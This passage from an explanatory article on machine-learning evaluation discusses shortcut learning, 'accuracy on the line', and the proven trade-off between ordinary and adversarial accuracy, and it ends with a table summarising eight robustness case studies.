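When 80% of the backgrounds match, the model that uses the background as a shortcut loses 5.6 points from the shift but still scores higher than the other model. A researcher who chose between them on this test would therefore choose the model with the shortcut. The other model scores higher only if fewer than about 68% of the backgrounds match.

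Experiments with text classifiers show the same reversal. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for a rule that works equally well in several training environments. Across nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, ordinary training was 2.2 to 11.7 points more accurate on familiar data, but 6.9 to 58.1 points less accurate when the researchers inverted the shortcut.

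Salaudeen and colleagues audited widely used benchmarks and found that most still show accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), they recommend prioritizing benchmarks that don't show it and not averaging results across datasets. They also suggest looking for events, such as a pandemic, that change correlations naturally.

However, accuracy on the line suggests a weak test only if some of the models compared rely on the spurious feature. If none of them used the background, their accuracies on the original data and on a test that reversed the background would still rise together. The absence of a line doesn't show that a test is good, either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant inputs can be enough to turn the correlation negative, so a poorly labelled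 benchmark could pass this check.

If backgrounds will match 80% of the time wherever people use the model, a test with 80% matching backgrounds correctly predicts which model will make fewer mistakes. The same test is misspecified as a measure of reliance on the background, so problems arise when people use its results as evidence that a model has no shortcuts.

### When robustness costs accuracy

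In the examples so far, a more robust model has been less accurate only because a shortcut helps on ordinary data. But Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) prove in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that, in a simple setting, no training method can avoid a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on adversarial examples.

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) sets out a version of their example. Each item has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. A strong feature $x_0$ equals the label 90% of the time and its opposite the other 10%. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution:

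$$x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal{N}\!\left(\frac{10\,y}{\sqrt d},\,1\right).$$

With 10,000 weak features, each has a mean of +0.1 or −0.1, depending on the label, and a standard deviation of 1. Each one alone predicts the label only about 54% of the time. Their average has a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its mean is ten standard deviations from zero and its sign almost always matches the label. To get the highest ordinary accuracy, a model should use the weak features and ignore the strong one.

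An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can move each weak feature by 0.2 against the label, which turns a mean of +0.1 into −0.1. The accuracy of a model that uses the weak features then falls from almost 100% to almost 0%. A model that uses only the strong feature stays at 90%, since a change of 0.2 can't turn +1 into −1.

Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. After the attack, an item whose strong feature is correct has weak features that point to the wrong label. It then looks exactly like one of the 10% of unattacked items whose strong feature is wrong and whose weak features are right. A model that labels those unattacked items correctly must therefore mislabel the attacked ones. In this example, any model with 99% accuracy without an attack has at most 9% accuracy under one.

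The argument depends on the attacker pushing thousands of features in the same harmful direction. If each weak feature moved by 0.2 in a random direction instead, the average would typically change by only 0.002, and the model's predictions would hardly change. So the proof concerns worst-case changes and gives no reason to expect a trade-off between accuracy and robustness to ordinary noise. The proof also requires a strong feature that is sometimes wrong. If $x_0$ always equalled the label, a model could use it alone and be perfectly accurate and robust.

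The weak features are real evidence in this invented world, so they aren't spurious in the way that a hospital's marker is. But giving them up lowers accuracy. Similarly, worst-group training on Waterbirds made a network less accurate on average when it gave up useful evidence from the background. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) proposes that models should rely on the causes of the answer instead of unstable correlations, because causes keep their predictive value when the environment changes. Such models would still lose accuracy on the original data, where the unstable correlations help.

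Tsipras and colleagues report that their theory matches what happens in more complex settings, and that robust networks learn features closer to those people perceive. Later work suggests that the trade-off is less general than their paper's title might imply. According to *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023), a survey of conflicts between the aims of AI developers, training against attacks may raise accuracy when the training set is small and is likely to lower it when the set is large. The survey also finds that accuracy and robustness probably improve together if robustness means resistance to wrong labels in the training data. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) examines a related finding, that training against attacks can make a model worse under distribution shift, and identifies counterexamples when the permitted changes are small. The proof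 by Tsipras and colleagues still holds under its assumptions, but real data may not satisfy them.

### The eight cases compared

Ordinary accuracy is a good first guide to which model will do better on new data from a similar source. But the more accurate model can do worse when a shortcut stops working, and accuracy doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed over groups or individual questions. The table summarises what each case adds. The effect sizes aren't comparable, because some studies chose items or changes to cause failures and others did not.

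| What researchers changed | Main measure | What accuracy concealed | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and texture in photographs | Corruption error, before and after subtracting errors on clean images | ResNet-50 lost about as many points as the much less accurate AlexNet | As a share of its starting accuracy, ResNet-50 lost less |
| The background behind a bird | Worst-group accuracy | A network with 97.3% average accuracy got 60.0% in its worst group | The background is often good evidence, and ignoring it can cause more errors overall |
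| Hospitals, markers and drains in X-rays; wording in medical questions | AUC at another hospital; share of decisions changed | High scores came partly from recognising where an image was taken | Some of these details are clinically informative, and hospitals also differ in patients and labels |
| Sentence pairs, by removing the premise or rearranging its words | Accuracy from the hypothesis alone; accuracy on a challenge set | BERT scored 84.1% on ordinary pairs and 0% when subject and object were swapped | Constructed sentences can't show how often a model fails on ordinary text |
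| Separators, labels and option order in prompts | Gap between the best and worst format | GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% to 78.6% with different separators | Scoring programs missed many correct answers |
| Names, numbers and irrelevant clauses in word problems | Accuracy compared with the same problem without the clause | An irrelevant clause lowered GPT-4o from 94.9% to 63.1% | Some clauses are ambiguous, and there are no human scores for comparison |
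| Meaningless text before a question | Average change per question; loss on the worst tenth | GPT-5.5's GPQA accuracy barely changed, but it lost 12.2 points on its worst tenth of questions | Any trivial edit might do the same, and most models had reasoning turned off |
| Order, length and wording of graded answers | Share of verdicts changed by a swap; reward gain at equal length | Most of the gain in reward on general questions came from longer answers | Longer answers may win because they contain more information |
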